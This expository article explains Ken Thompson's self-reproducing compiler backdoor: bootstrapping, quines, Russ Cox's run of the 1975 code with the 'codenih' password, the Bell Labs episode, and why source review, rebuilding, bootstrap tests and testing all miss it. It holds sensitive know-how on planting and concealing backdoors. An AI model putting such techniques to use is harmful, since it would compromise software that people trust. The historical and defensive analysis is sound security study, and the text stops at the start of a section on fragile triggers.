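# Compiler backdoors that survive source inspection and the limits of auditing built artifacts

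## Source code, built programs and the two ways of checking them

A compiler is a program that translates the text programmers write into the program a computer runs. An attacker who alters a compiler can make it add a backdoor, a hidden way in, to other programs as it translates them, without changing their text. Reviewers can therefore read every line of a program's text and find nothing wrong, while the program built from that text still contains a backdoor. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), made the problem famous by describing a compiler backdoor that also copies itself into later versions of the compiler.

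The problem also applies to any other artifact whose behaviour people must infer from how it was made or how it performs on tests. A trained neural network is one example, since no human-readable text specifies what it will do.

### From text to machine code

Wheeler (2009) defines the basic terms in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a dissertation on one method for exposing altered compilers. Source code is a representation of a program that people can usually read and a compiler can translate into an executable. An executable is data that a computing environment can run directly. A compiler is itself an executable that translates source code into another executable. Many programmers call an executable a "binary", but Wheeler avoids that word because all data in a modern computer is binary.

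A very small program is enough to show the translation. The University of Washington's *CSE 351 Section 5* (2012), a set of teaching slides, follows this function in the C language, which adds two whole numbers:

```
int sum(int x, int y)
{
  int t = x+y;
  return t;
}
```

The compiler first turns the text into assembly language, a notation with roughly one line for each instruction the processor can carry out. An assembler then encodes each line as bytes, and a linker joins the bytes to those of other files and libraries to make a complete executable. For an older 32-bit processor, the function becomes seven instructions in 13 bytes:

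| Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | push %ebp | saves the calling program's position in memory |
| 89 e5 | mov %esp,%ebp | sets up a position for this function |
| 8b 45 0c | mov 0xc(%ebp),%eax | loads one number into a register |
| 03 45 08 | add 0x8(%ebp),%eax | adds the other number to it |
| 89 ec | mov %ebp,%esp | clears the function's working area |
| 5d | pop %ebp | restores the saved position |
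| c3 | ret | returns to the calling program |

The names x, y and t do not appear in these bytes. Nothing in them corresponds to the variable t, because the total stays in the register where the calling program reads it. A tool called a disassembler can turn the bytes back into assembly language, but only approximately, and it cannot recover the programmer's names or comments from the instructions alone.

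A given source text can also have more than one correct translation. *x86-64 Assembly*, a set of course notes from COMS 4995 Advanced Systems Programming, shows a similar function compiled in two ways for a 64-bit processor. Without optimization, the compiler produces ten instructions in 29 bytes, and the program copies both numbers to memory and back before adding them. At the first level of optimization, it produces three instructions in nine bytes, and none of them is an "add" instruction. The compiler instead uses an instruction meant for calculating memory addresses, which does the same arithmetic faster. Anyone checking that the nine bytes add two numbers would need to know that trick, and an industrial compiler applies many such tricks across a very large program. Wheeler judges it impractical to compare a compiler's executable with its source by hand, given how large and complex compilers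 are and how often they change.

### Where a first compiler comes from

A compiler is a program, so its own source code also has to be translated. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. Such a self-compiling compiler can build its own next version but not its first, because the new language doesn't have a compiler yet. To bootstrap it, programmers write an initial compiler in a language that already works, use it to translate a compiler written in the new language, and then build each later version with the one before.

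C came about through several such steps. Ritchie (1993), who designed C, traces its origins in *The Development of the C Language* to a small computer at Bell Labs, the PDP-7, where Doug McIlroy had made a version of TMG, a language for writing compilers. Ritchie (2002), in a mailing-list reply titled *bringing up the fist [sic] C compiler*, adds that McIlroy wrote TMG first in assembly language and then in TMG itself. Thompson used TMG to write a compiler for a new language, B, and once it worked he rewrote it in B. In 1971 Ritchie began extending B into what became C. By the time of Thompson's lecture, the C compiler was written in C.

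Current practice is much the same. According to *What Bootstrapping does*, a chapter in the rustc-dev-guide, the handbook for Rust compiler developers, the first Rust compiler was written in another language, OCaml. Its developers abandoned that program long ago, and a modern Rust compiler can only be built with a slightly older one. The build script downloads a recent compiler as an executable and uses it to compile the current source. The resulting compiler then compiles the source again to produce the version that users receive. So even a person who builds Rust from its source starts with an executable that somebody else built, and that executable was built with an earlier compiler, in a chain that goes back to the OCaml program.

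### When an executable matches its source

One source text can have many correct translations, so "correct" has to be defined by behaviour rather than bytes. In Wheeler's terms, an executable corresponds to a piece of source code if and only if running the executable always gives the behaviour that the source specifies, as long as the environment it runs in behaves correctly. The 29-byte and nine-byte versions of the adding function both correspond to the same line of C. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2+2. Two sound compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both must print the same answer.

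Because the definition includes the word "always", an executable that follows its source on every input except one does not correspond to it. The programmer's intentions don't matter, so an executable that reproduces a mistake in its source still corresponds to it. The clause about the environment means that a wrong result doesn't count against correspondence if the executable is sound and the fault lies elsewhere, such as in the processor.

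Wheeler calls an executable corrupted if it does not correspond to its supposed source, and maliciously corrupted if somebody caused the mismatch on purpose. An accidental compiler bug can therefore produce corrupted executables too. No general procedure can determine whether an executable is corrupted by comparing behaviour, because the equivalence of two executables is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can judge it correctly for every pair.

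Wheeler reproduces a small example of malicious corruption using two Lisp compilers from work by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and the other deliberately corrupt. Both compilers produce identical machine code for a short program that computes factorials. Wheeler then gives them a one-line stand-in for a login program, whose source returns "This is the CORRECT login". The correct compiler produces a program that returns those words, but the corrupt one produces a program that returns "This is the INCORRECT login". Inspecting the login program's source does not reveal the change, because the source is harmless and the compiler introduced the changed word.

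### A login program with one extra password

A real attacker would want something less conspicuous than a changed message. The example in Thompson's lecture is the Unix login command, which asks for a user's password and checks it before letting the user in. His altered version still accepts the correct password, but it also accepts one particular password, known to the attacker, that works for any account on the system.

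Such a backdoor has two parts. The trigger is the condition, chosen by the attacker, that starts the hidden behaviour, in this case someone typing the secret password. The payload is the hidden behaviour itself, in this case letting the attacker in. Unless someone types the secret password, the program behaves exactly like a login program without a backdoor.

A trigger can be a date or a piece of source code, as well as something a person types. Wheeler recounts how Roger Duronio, a system administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, hid a program of a few lines that checked the date. On March 4, 2002, it made more than 1,000 of the company's 1,500 networked computers start deleting files. In Goerigk's corrupt compiler, the trigger is the login source. The compiler compares the source it receives with a stored copy of the login source, and if they match, its payload is to compile a different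 program instead. The factorial program came out clean because its source didn't match.

### Testing and inspection

The two basic ways to look for hidden behaviour of this kind are testing and inspection. Testing means running the artifact on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Inspection means reading the artifact or the material used to make it. People and software tools can do either. Wheeler uses the standard terms dynamic analysis and static analysis for much the same division.

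Testing has the advantage of checking the executable that people will use, but it covers only the inputs someone tried. Suppose the secret password is eight characters long, each a digit or a case-sensitive letter. There are 62⁸ such passwords, or about 218 trillion. A tester who tries a million different ones at random has roughly a one in 218 million chance of hitting the right one, and more random testing barely improves the odds. If every guess misses, the tester sees a million correct refusals.

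Inspection can in principle find a trigger without setting it off. Someone reading the source of a login program can see a comparison with a fixed password without having to guess the password. Inspectors can also search executables for suspicious signs. Wheeler describes heuristics that search for stored values that look like passwords, network functions in programs that don't need them, and calls to the clock that might belong to a time bomb. But many malicious programs show none of these signs, and reading machine code in bulk is slow and hard, so reviewers mostly read the source when it is available.

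Source inspection has had some successes. Around 1994, a developer at the software company Borland built an account into the Interbase database with the username "politically" and the password "correct". It gave complete control over the database, and customers could not remove it by normal means. Public releases included the account for years, and ordinary use did not expose it. Outside developers found it within six months of the program becoming open source in July 2000.

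The Interbase developers could also confirm what they had read by trying the name and password on a running copy. Someone who finds no backdoor in the source has no comparable way to confirm that result. The absence of a backdoor in the source shows that the executable has none only if the executable corresponds to the source, and reading the source cannot establish that. Wheeler observes that many security evaluations assume this correspondence. Ordinary practice gives little reason to assume it. The programmer Russ Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, writes that even for open source systems such as Linux "approximately no one checks" whether the distributed executables match the source. Cox also points out that the problem is old. A 1974 US Air Force report on the Multics operating system suggested requiring source code so that buyers could inspect a system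 on delivery, and it raised a backdoor of this kind as a possible obstacle.

### Accidental and planted faults

The value of a clean check depends a good deal on whether the fault it might have missed was accidental. Thompson remarks that his change to the compiler would be called a "bug" if it were not deliberate, but that "Trojan horse" is the right name because it is deliberate. Security researchers make the same distinction. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 actual flaws. As the later taxonomy *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* summarizes it, the scheme first separates intentional flaws from inadvertent ones, then divides the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious. The Interbase account may belong in the non-malicious group, though that made it no less dangerous. Jim Starkey, who founded the project but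 left before the account appeared, believed it was meant to let one part of the database communicate with another.

Accidental faults are not designed to evade checks. Programmers tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a tool that looks for common mistakes finds many of them, and a long run of clean tests on realistic inputs is fair evidence that failures on similar inputs will be rare. Someone planting a backdoor, however, knows which checks are usual and can build around them. Wheeler notes that an attacker can repeatedly run the available analysis tools on the malicious code and change it until none of them reports anything. An attacker can also disguise the code as an ordinary mistake, which makes it deniable. In 2003 somebody tried to insert two lines into the source of the Linux kernel that used "=" where a reader would expect "==". In C, "=" assigns a value and "==" compares two values,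 and programmers often confuse them by accident. The project's change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers who examined the lines quickly recognized an attack. Those developers could read the altered lines, but a reviewer has no altered lines to read when the source is clean and only the executable is corrupted.

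## How a compiler backdoor copies itself with no trace in the source

The idea of a backdoor that survives only in a compiler's executable goes back to *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974), an Air Force report on Honeywell's time-sharing operating system, Multics. The report starts from a weakness in the ordinary "trap door", its term for a backdoor. An attacker can patch the executable of one part of the system without changing the source, but recompiling that part removes the patch. Altering the compiler avoids this problem. Most of ring 0, Multics's most privileged code, was written in PL/1. An altered PL/1 compiler could detect that it was compiling a ring 0 module and add a backdoor to the executable, while leaving it out of the printed listing. Because the compiler was itself written in PL/1, it could also insert the alteration into the new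 executable whenever somebody used it to recompile the compiler.

Karger and Schell proposed the compiler trap door in a single paragraph and added in a footnote that it would work just as well in an assembler. They expected it to be much more complex than the other trap doors they described, because the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the compiler's design. They still estimated its cost at only about five times that of their other break-ins, which came to less than $4,000. They noted that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a small sum.

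Karger and Schell did not build a compiler trap door, but they did plant a simpler one in the Multics development system at MIT. *Thirty Years Later* (2002), their retrospective, recounts how they confirmed that Honeywell had then shipped it to the Pentagon. It was discovered about a year after their original report was published, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system and remove any patches to the executables. A compiler trap door would have defeated that precaution. The US government's later criteria for secure systems took account of this by requiring vendors of class A1 systems to generate new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict configuration control.

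In his lecture, Thompson credited the idea to this report but could not name it. He cited it only as "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to send him the details. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### A program that prints itself

Thompson gave the lecture in October 1983 and built up to the attack in three stages. The first is an exercise from his college days, writing a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a quine.

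The obvious approach fails. If a program consists of a print command followed by some text in quotation marks, the quoted text would have to include the print command, the quotation marks and the quoted text itself. The program is always longer than what it prints. The way out is to store most of the program as text and then use that text twice, once as data to print inside quotation marks and once as the code around it. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025) explains a version in the language Python that needs only two lines:

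```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name s. The second line prints that text, replacing the placeholder %r with s itself. Python inserts the stored text as a programmer would type it, including the quotation marks. The \n stands for a line break, and the doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The output is therefore "s = " followed by the stored text in quotation marks, then a second line containing the print command. This matches the original program character for character, so running the output produces the same program again.

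Thompson's own example, in C, works the same way. It stores the body of the program as a list of more than 200 character codes, prints the list as numbers, and then prints it again as text. He concedes that the program does not quite print itself, but prints another program that does. His later steps rely on two properties of the example. Another program can easily write a program of this kind, and a self-reproducing program can copy any amount of extra material along with itself. For example, if a programmer adds the comment "# hello" to the end of the second line of the Python version, and the same characters just before the closing quotation mark in the first, the program prints itself with the comment included. The extra material could also be code that does something.

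### A fact that survives only in the executable

Thompson's second stage concerns a harmless feature of compilers that compile themselves. C programmers write \n inside a piece of text to stand for a new line, and the compiler converts those two characters into the code number for a new line. In an idealized version of the compiler's source, the compiler returns '\n' when it reads a backslash followed by n. This definition is circular, since it uses the notation it defines, but it works because the compiler that translates this source already contains the number and puts it into the new executable.

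Now suppose that the programmers want to add \v, for a vertical tab. They cannot write the matching circular line straight away, because the existing compiler has no number for \v and rejects it. They proceed as follows:

1. They look up the vertical tab in a table of character codes and find that it is 11.
2. They write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it with the old compiler and install the result.
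3. They replace 11 in the source with '\v', which the new compiler accepts.

From then on the number is nowhere in the compiler's source, but every compiler built from that source contains it. Thompson called this the closest thing to a "learning" program he had seen. The number is harmless, and anyone can check it against the table.

The example is not yet an attack, because the finished source still contains a visible '\v', which makes the compiler put 11 into its successor. An attacker wants no trace of the backdoor in the source, so the compiler must have some other cue for adding the hidden code. The third stage provides one.

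### Two Trojan horses

The central routine of Thompson's idealized compiler translates a line of source. He adds a test before this step, so that if the source matches a certain pattern, the compiler translates something else instead. When the pattern comes from the Unix login command, the compiler substitutes a version of login that also accepts an extra password. This is the first Trojan horse, and on its own it would soon be noticed, since even a casual reader of the compiler's source would become suspicious.

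The second Trojan horse uses the same kind of test, but its pattern comes from the compiler's source. When the compiler is translating a compiler, it inserts both Trojan horses. If it inserted only the one aimed at login, the next compiler would produce a backdoored login but could not pass anything on, and the compiler after that would be clean. The second Trojan horse therefore has to insert its own text as well, including the part that does the inserting. The self-reproducing program solves this problem, and it carries the two Trojan horses as its extra material.

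The attacker installs both Trojan horses by the same steps used to add the vertical tab. The attacker writes them into the compiler's source, compiles it with a clean compiler, installs the resulting executable as the official compiler, and then restores the original source. The installed compiler inserts both Trojan horses whenever it compiles the clean compiler source, and it adds the extra password whenever it compiles the clean source of login. This is a self-reproducing compiler backdoor, and its use is often called the trusting trust attack, after the lecture's title.

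Thompson said he could have put the backdoor in any other program that handles programs, such as an assembler, a loader (which puts an executable into memory) or the processor's microcode. The lower the level, the harder such a backdoor would be to detect.

### The code from 1975

The printed lecture only outlines the attack. For decades many readers took it for a thought experiment, although Thompson had written the program about eight years before the lecture. At a conference in March 2023 he said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox watched the recording that September, asked Thompson for the code, and published it with notes in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*. The same files had been public since July, when a Unix archive posted one of Ritchie's old tapes, but nobody had noticed them.

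Cox could date the code quite closely because it cannot reproduce itself on the fifth edition of Unix, from June 1974, given how that edition's compiler handled its input, and the files have modification times of June 19, 1975. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox had thought such a backdoor would have to work on the compiler's internal representation of a program, and at first he could not believe how small it was. Karger and Schell had expected complexity for a similar reason. Thompson avoided that complexity by working on the program's text. His code sits in the preprocessor, which reads the source line by line before translation starts, and adds words to certain lines. The rest of the compiler then translates the altered text as usual, and the source files on disk remain unchanged.

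To backdoor login, the code only has to alter one line. It compares each incoming line with the line in login.c that encrypts the password a user has typed, and when they match, it appends a short test. If the typed password is "codenih", the added instructions move login's two reading positions to the ends of the passwords it is about to compare, so the check succeeds.

The compiler takes more care, because the backdoor has to add material in three places in cc.c, the source file that contains the preprocessor. The code uses a counter to keep track of where it is:

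- It first waits for a distinctive line that is unlikely to occur in any other program. This line stays unchanged, but the counter goes from 0 to 1.
- The next target is the start of the loop that reads input. Many programs might contain the same words, so the code acts on them only if the counter is at 1. It appends a call to itself, so that the new compiler will also inspect every line it reads.
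- The last target is the instruction that writes out the preprocessor's remaining output. Here the code appends a call to a second function, whose job is reproduction, and it also runs that function at the end of the file to add the complete text of the backdoor to cc.c.

The second function is a quine in the style of the lecture. It stores the backdoor's text as a list of numbers, with a percent sign marking where the list itself belongs. It prints the text before the percent sign, then the whole text as numbers, then the text after the sign. The 20-line script is needed only once, to prepare the first copy. It strips out the tabs, converts the text to numbers and puts them in place. In Cox's run, the script turned a 1,314-byte file into one of 7,576 bytes.

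The compiler had an option for printing the preprocessor's output, which would have shown the added words. To avoid discovery, Thompson also made the backdoor do nothing when that option was on.

Because the backdoor matched exact text, it depended on a few lines of two particular files staying the same. If Ritchie had happened to reword the distinctive first line in cc.c, the counter would have stayed at 0, and the next compiler would have been built without the backdoor.

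### Running it on clean source

Cox ran the code on an emulator of the sixth edition of Unix. He copied cc.c, added the two calls by hand and put the 7,576 bytes at the end, which increased the file from 12,902 bytes to 20,501. He then compiled both the altered copy and the untouched original with the system's clean compiler, and used each result to compile the untouched original again. The sizes were as follows:

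| Compiler used | Source compiled | Size of the resulting executable |
|---|---|---|
| clean | original | 10,724 bytes |
| clean | altered | 12,918 bytes |
| clean, rebuilt | original | 10,724 bytes |
| corrupted | original | 12,918 bytes |

The last row shows the attack in operation. Its source is the same as in the first row and contains no backdoor, but the executable is 2,194 bytes larger. At first the two corrupted executables differed in six bytes, because each contained the name of the file it was compiled from and Cox had given the altered copy a different name. One more round of compiling removed the difference, and from then on the corrupted compiler reproduced itself exactly.

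Cox installed the corrupted compiler as the system's official one and rebuilt the compiler and the login program from their clean sources. The new compiler was again 12,918 bytes. He then logged out and logged back in as "root", the account with full control of the machine, with the password "codenih".

The method also works on modern systems. Cox wrote a similar backdoor for the modern Go compiler, again by intercepting the source text as the compiler reads it. Its joke payload makes a program that should print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. He installed the altered compiler, discarded his source changes, confirmed that the source was identical to the official version, and rebuilt the compiler from it. Programs built with the new compiler still printed "backdoored!" instead of "hello, world".

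### The episode at Bell Labs

Thompson also tried his backdoor on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), which built Unix tools for other programmers at Bell Labs in Piscataway, New Jersey. (Some retellings name a different group, but Cox compared many of them and settled on PWB.) John Mashey, a member of PWB, gave his recollections in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018). People then got new Unix software by getting onto Thompson's machine and copying it. Ritchie kept adding features to C and using them in the compiler's own source, so an old compiler usually could not compile the new one. PWB therefore had to take the executable along with the source.

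Accounts differ on how much Thompson did to get the compiler copied. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalls that somebody at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it. Thompson said in 2023 that he "got somebody to steal it" under controlled conditions and then watched to see whether they would find the backdoor. According to Mashey, people in PWB had been needling Thompson and Ritchie about security problems shortly before.

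Accounts of what happened next differ. Wheeler wrote in his dissertation that nobody ever detected the attack. In a message to the same mailing-list thread as McIlroy's, Thompson (2021) wrote that PWB recompiled the compiler and it came out one byte larger, then did it again and got another byte. He wrote that they experimented until they had broken the self-reproducing part, but he was not sure whether they ever realized what was going on. He was more definite in 2023, when he said that the group broke the backdoor through some technical effect but "didn't find out what it was". Cox also reports that PWB noticed something was wrong because the compiler kept growing, and that the group eventually ended up with a clean one.

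The extra byte came from a bug of Thompson's that added one more zero to a piece of stored text each time the compiler rebuilt itself. Cox infers that this was the list of numbers that holds the backdoor's own text. The published code does not have the bug, and Thompson did not keep the version that did. Cox tried to reconstruct the bug by making the reproducing function run to the full length of the list instead of stopping at the first zero, but he doubts the original looked like that. He also notes that the file must have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild, rather than one byte every time, because Unix then rounded executables up to an even number of bytes.

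Mashey, who was on the receiving end, tells it differently. He and Ritchie described the episode online on November 4, 1982, almost a year before the lecture, and Plotnick (1983) reposted their messages in *Need trojan horse info*. Mashey wrote that a function name gave the backdoor away. An executable can include a list of the names of its functions, and the compiler's list had one that never appeared in the source. In the 2018 interview he added that he thought his officemate had spotted the name, and that he himself then went onto Thompson's machine and found the code. Ritchie's message gives a third ending, in which the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied the preprocessor's executable from another system. That would have removed the backdoor from the compiler at once, whether or not the person copying it knew it was there.

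Mashey's account deserves the most weight on whether the backdoor was detected. He is the only one of these witnesses who belonged to PWB, he wrote his version down before the lecture made the story famous, and he repeated its main point 36 years later. Thompson was outside the group, and in 2021 he left open whether its members had understood. The claim that the backdoor was "never detected" is therefore probably wrong. The reports of the compiler's growth and of the stray name could both be true, since people puzzled by a growing compiler have good reason to look through its list of functions, but neither of Mashey's accounts mentions growth.

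Nobody discovers the backdoor by reading the source alone in any of the versions. Both clues were in the executable, and both came from Thompson's carelessness. Mashey said in 1982 that the group would never have found the backdoor if Thompson had not been "lazy" and made the extra code a separate function, and that probably nobody would have worked out what had happened if he had not left his files lying around on the research machine.

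The backdoor does not seem to have spread any further. Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had ever included it, but admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency was then acquiring the system. Mashey remembers overhearing Thompson and the cryptographer Robert Morris joke about trying it on the agency, until Morris remarked that its people had no real sense of humour. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, reports a rumour that the altered login reached the company BBN and let someone log in as "kt". Thompson told Cox that this could not have happened. Cox adds that the code accepts "codenih" only as a password for an existing account, so it could not have let in "kt" on a machine without an account of that name.

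## Why source review, rebuilding and testing all come out clean

By most accounts, Thompson's backdoor attracted attention at Bell Labs because the compiler kept growing and its executable contained a stray function name. Suppose a more careful attacker avoids both mistakes. The defenders have the compiler's complete source code, the executable they use every day, and plenty of time for the usual checks. Each check relies on an assumption that the backdoor can make false without causing the check to fail.

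### Reading the source

Source review supports conclusions about the running program only if the executable corresponds to the source. When it does, careful review can work very well. Wheeler points to OpenBSD, an operating system with an excellent security record, whose developers regularly review its source code for security holes. A corrupted compiler breaks the correspondence without changing the source. The reviewers' conclusions about the source are still right, but the computer runs instructions that do not come from any line they read.

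A mathematical proof that a compiler's source is correct can also miss the backdoor. Goerigk (2000), in *Compiler Verification Revisited*, proved that verifying the source does not guarantee a correct compiler. His counterexample was the corrupt Lisp compiler that returns the "INCORRECT login". *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2* (Würthinger, 2006), a student thesis, reworks the example and describes such a proof. Its main theorem is that for every well-formed source program, if the compiled program gives a result, it is the same result an interpreter gives when it runs the source directly. The proof takes more than 100 smaller theorems and is more complex than the compiler. But the proof is about the compiler's source, and it applies to an executable only if some other compiler translated that source correctly.

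Reading more source would help if the backdoor had once been published. Wheeler notes that an attacker could put it openly into one version of the compiler's source, wait for people to compile that version, and remove it from a later one. Anyone who read all the past versions would find it. But Thompson's method does not require publishing the altered source, which only has to exist on the attacker's machine while it is being compiled.

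### Rebuilding the program

People who distrust a supplied executable can build their own from the source and compare the two files. If an attacker has merely swapped one executable for another, the rebuilt program lacks the alteration and the comparison reveals it. This check depends on the compiler used for rebuilding being clean. A corrupted compiler puts the same backdoor into the new executable, so the two files are identical, which looks like independent confirmation that the supplied program matches its source.

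Attackers have altered compilers outside the laboratory. Wheeler describes Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that modified installed Delphi compilers. Every program built with an infected compiler carried the virus, even if its source code was clean.

Some variations on rebuilding only shift the vulnerability to another program. A buyer who accepts only source code, with no executables, still needs a compiler to build it. Programmers can instead use an interpreted language, where a program called an interpreter runs the source directly, but the interpreter ultimately depends on machine code that an attacker can target.

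### The self-regeneration test

Compiler developers have a routine check for compilers that build themselves. The self-regeneration test consists of compiling a compiler's source with the compiler itself and checking that the same executable comes out. It is the last step of a longer procedure, the compiler bootstrap test, which the developers of GCC (a widely used C compiler) and many other compilers run:

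1. Compile the source with some existing compiler to produce executable A.
2. Compile the same source with A to produce B.
3. Compile it once more with B to produce C.
4. Check that B and C are identical, byte for byte.

A and B will usually differ because different compilers translated the source. But if both correspond to that source, they behave alike, so their outputs from the same input, B and C, should be the same.

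Wheeler reports Goerigk's formal version of this reasoning. B and C must be identical if the source and the existing compiler are correct, the compiler is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), every compilation finishes, and the hardware works. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one of these conditions failed, which makes the test good at catching accidental errors. But B and C can match even when a condition fails. For example, they would still match if the compiler mishandled a language feature that its own source never uses.

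A self-reproducing backdoor passes the self-regeneration test for a different reason. If F(x) is the executable that compiler x produces from the clean compiler source, then x passes the test exactly when F(x) = x, meaning that x is a fixed point of F. A clean compiler that has built itself is a fixed point. A corrupted compiler is also one, because the clean source triggers its payload, which outputs another copy of the corrupted compiler.

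Wheeler adapted Goerigk's two compilers, one clean and one corrupted, to Common Lisp, which was more widely available. He confirmed that both regenerated themselves from the correct compiler source, even though they translated the login program differently. When Cox ran Thompson's code, it also settled into producing exact copies of itself.

Many different compilers reproduce themselves exactly and so pass the test. Changing one character of the secret password in a corrupted compiler gives a different corrupted compiler that also reproduces itself exactly. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95⁷, or about 70 trillion, possible seven-character passwords. A single backdoor design therefore gives about 70 trillion corrupted compilers that pass. The clean compiler passes too, so defenders cannot tell from a pass which compiler they have.

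Comparing several successive executables byte for byte can catch a backdoor that copies itself badly. The version that reached the Programmer's Workbench group grew as it rebuilt itself, so it was not a fixed point, and this test would have shown a mismatch.

### Testing the program

Testing examines the executable directly, by running it. It exposes a backdoor only if the trigger is among the inputs that somebody tries.

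Thompson's password, "codenih", had seven characters. Suppose testers try a million of the 7 × 10¹³ possible seven-character passwords at random and never break in. If p is the chance that a random password works, the chance of a million failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a million. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million passwords work.

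Their conclusion is true. With one secret password, a randomly chosen password works 1 time in 7 × 10¹³, a rate more than 200 million times lower than their bound. But the backdoor is still there, and an attacker who knows the secret password gets in every time.

Trying every seven-character password would take about 2,200 years at a thousand tries a second. At a million tries a second, it would take a little over two years, which might be feasible for an important system, but the attacker can multiply the work by 95 by adding another character. The testers would also have to guess that the trigger was a password of this length, when it could equally be a date or a particular sequence of failed logins.

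Using the source to choose test inputs is usually more efficient than guessing. Testers can, for example, make sure that their tests run every line and take every branch in the source. But the comparison with the secret password exists only in the executable, so tests that cover all of the login program's source can still miss it.

When testers examine the compiler instead of the login program, the inputs are source texts, and the triggers are the source of login and the source of the compiler. Wheeler discusses Constrained Random Testing, which generates many random programs, compiles each one with both the compiler under test and a reference compiler, and checks whether the resulting programs behave differently. The method can find accidental errors, but a random program will almost never match the source of login, and Wheeler considers the method extremely unlikely to expose a corrupted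 compiler.

Developers often compile the compiler's own source, and each bootstrap test activates the backdoor's trigger for that source. They see nothing wrong because they have no independent copy of the correct output to compare against. Testing finds a backdoor only if someone hits the trigger and also recognizes that the result is wrong.

Monitoring programs as they run faces the same difficulty, because a corrupted compiler reads source code and writes executables like any other compiler. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), an early analysis of how to detect viruses, even classifies any compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a legitimate virus. Such a compiler fits the paper's definition because it puts an evolved copy of itself into another program. In such a case, someone has to recognize which inputs trigger an attack to tell it from legitimate behaviour.

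### Reading the executable

The backdoor is present in the executable, so someone reading the machine code could find it, but only if the disassembler shows the code correctly and the reader can cope with the amount of it.

A disassembler is itself a compiled program, so a corrupted compiler could have another trigger for the disassembler's source, with a payload that makes the disassembler leave out the backdoor's instructions. Wheeler writes that Thompson's demonstration did this. According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, the victims noticed nothing even when they disassembled the files.

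The surviving code, which Cox published, does not support this story because it alters only login and the C compiler. The lost version that the Programmer's Workbench group copied may have done more, but Mashey recalled that a strange function name gave the backdoor away, which suggests that at least one inspection tool on that system worked properly. The danger is still real in principle, and defenders can reduce it by examining the file on a computer whose software has a different origin.

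The amount of code is harder to deal with. Wheeler reports that the main file of GCC 3.0.4, an old version of the compiler, has 6,247,750 bytes. Someone who read one byte a second for eight hours a day would need about 217 days to finish it, even without stopping to work out what the instructions did. Six other compiler files contain another 1.6 million bytes, not counting the separate assembler and linker. Software could compare the executable with its source automatically, but Wheeler expects such a tool to be about as complex as a compiler and hard to keep up to date.

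Inspectors do not always have to read everything, because a simple search for readable text would find some backdoors, such as Thompson's and Goerigk's. Thompson's backdoor carries its own 1,163-character source text as a list of character codes, which the executable stores as ordinary text. More than half of the 2,194 bytes that the backdoor adds are therefore readable C code, including the password and a line copied from the login program. Goerigk's corrupt compiler contains the words "THIS IS THE INCORRECT LOGIN" in its machine code.

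A more careful attacker could scramble the text so that the search found nothing suspicious. The scrambled text and the code to unscramble it would still take up space in the file. Inspectors could find both by comparing the file with an executable of the same compiler, built the same way but without the backdoor, if they had one.

### What undecidability rules out

Defenders might try to get a clean copy by compiling the source with a different compiler. The new executable would almost certainly differ from the suspect one even if both were clean. The defenders would then have to decide whether the two behave alike, and no procedure can do this for every pair of programs.

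Cohen gives a short proof. Suppose that a program D could examine any two programs and always answer correctly whether they behave alike. Now write two programs, P1 and P2, which both start by running D on the pair P1 and P2:

- If D answers "alike", P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they behave differently.
- If D answers "different", neither program prints anything, so they behave alike.

D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

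This result is closely related to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Running a program to see whether it stops is not enough, because a program still running after a million steps might stop at step 1,000,001. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) shows that a perfect virus detector would solve Turing's problem. Given any program, one can block any infection it might already cause and add an instruction at the end that infects a file. The modified program acts as a virus only if the original program stops, so the detector's answer would reveal whether the original stops.

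These proofs concern a single procedure that has to be right about all programs. Any candidate for D must give a wrong answer or no answer on some pair, but it could still be right about every compiler anyone has ever written. P1 and P2 defeat D because their behaviour depends on D's answer about them, and a compiler that defenders want to check need not have any similar structure.

Particular cases can be easy. Two identical executables behave alike in the same environment, and nobody has to analyse them to know this. If two executables give different results for the same input, and the source allows only one result, at least one of them is corrupted. People can also prove a particular executable correct. Würthinger proposes this as the remedy for Goerigk's example, with a proof about the compiled code instead of the source. Evans adds that real computers have finite memory, so in theory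 a long enough simulation would always show whether a program stops, although the number of steps is astronomical.

Defenders who know what a particular backdoor looks like can search for it. Cohen observes that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, but that an attacker can write a virus to evade any given scheme. In his example, a scheme blocks any program whose first line is 1234567, and the attacker changes the line to 123456. The main obstacles to checking a given compiler are therefore the amount of work and an opponent who can adapt to known checks.

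### Fragile triggers

The backdoor must also recognize the next version of the compiler, whose source does not exist yet, and do so quickly enough that nobody notices a delay.

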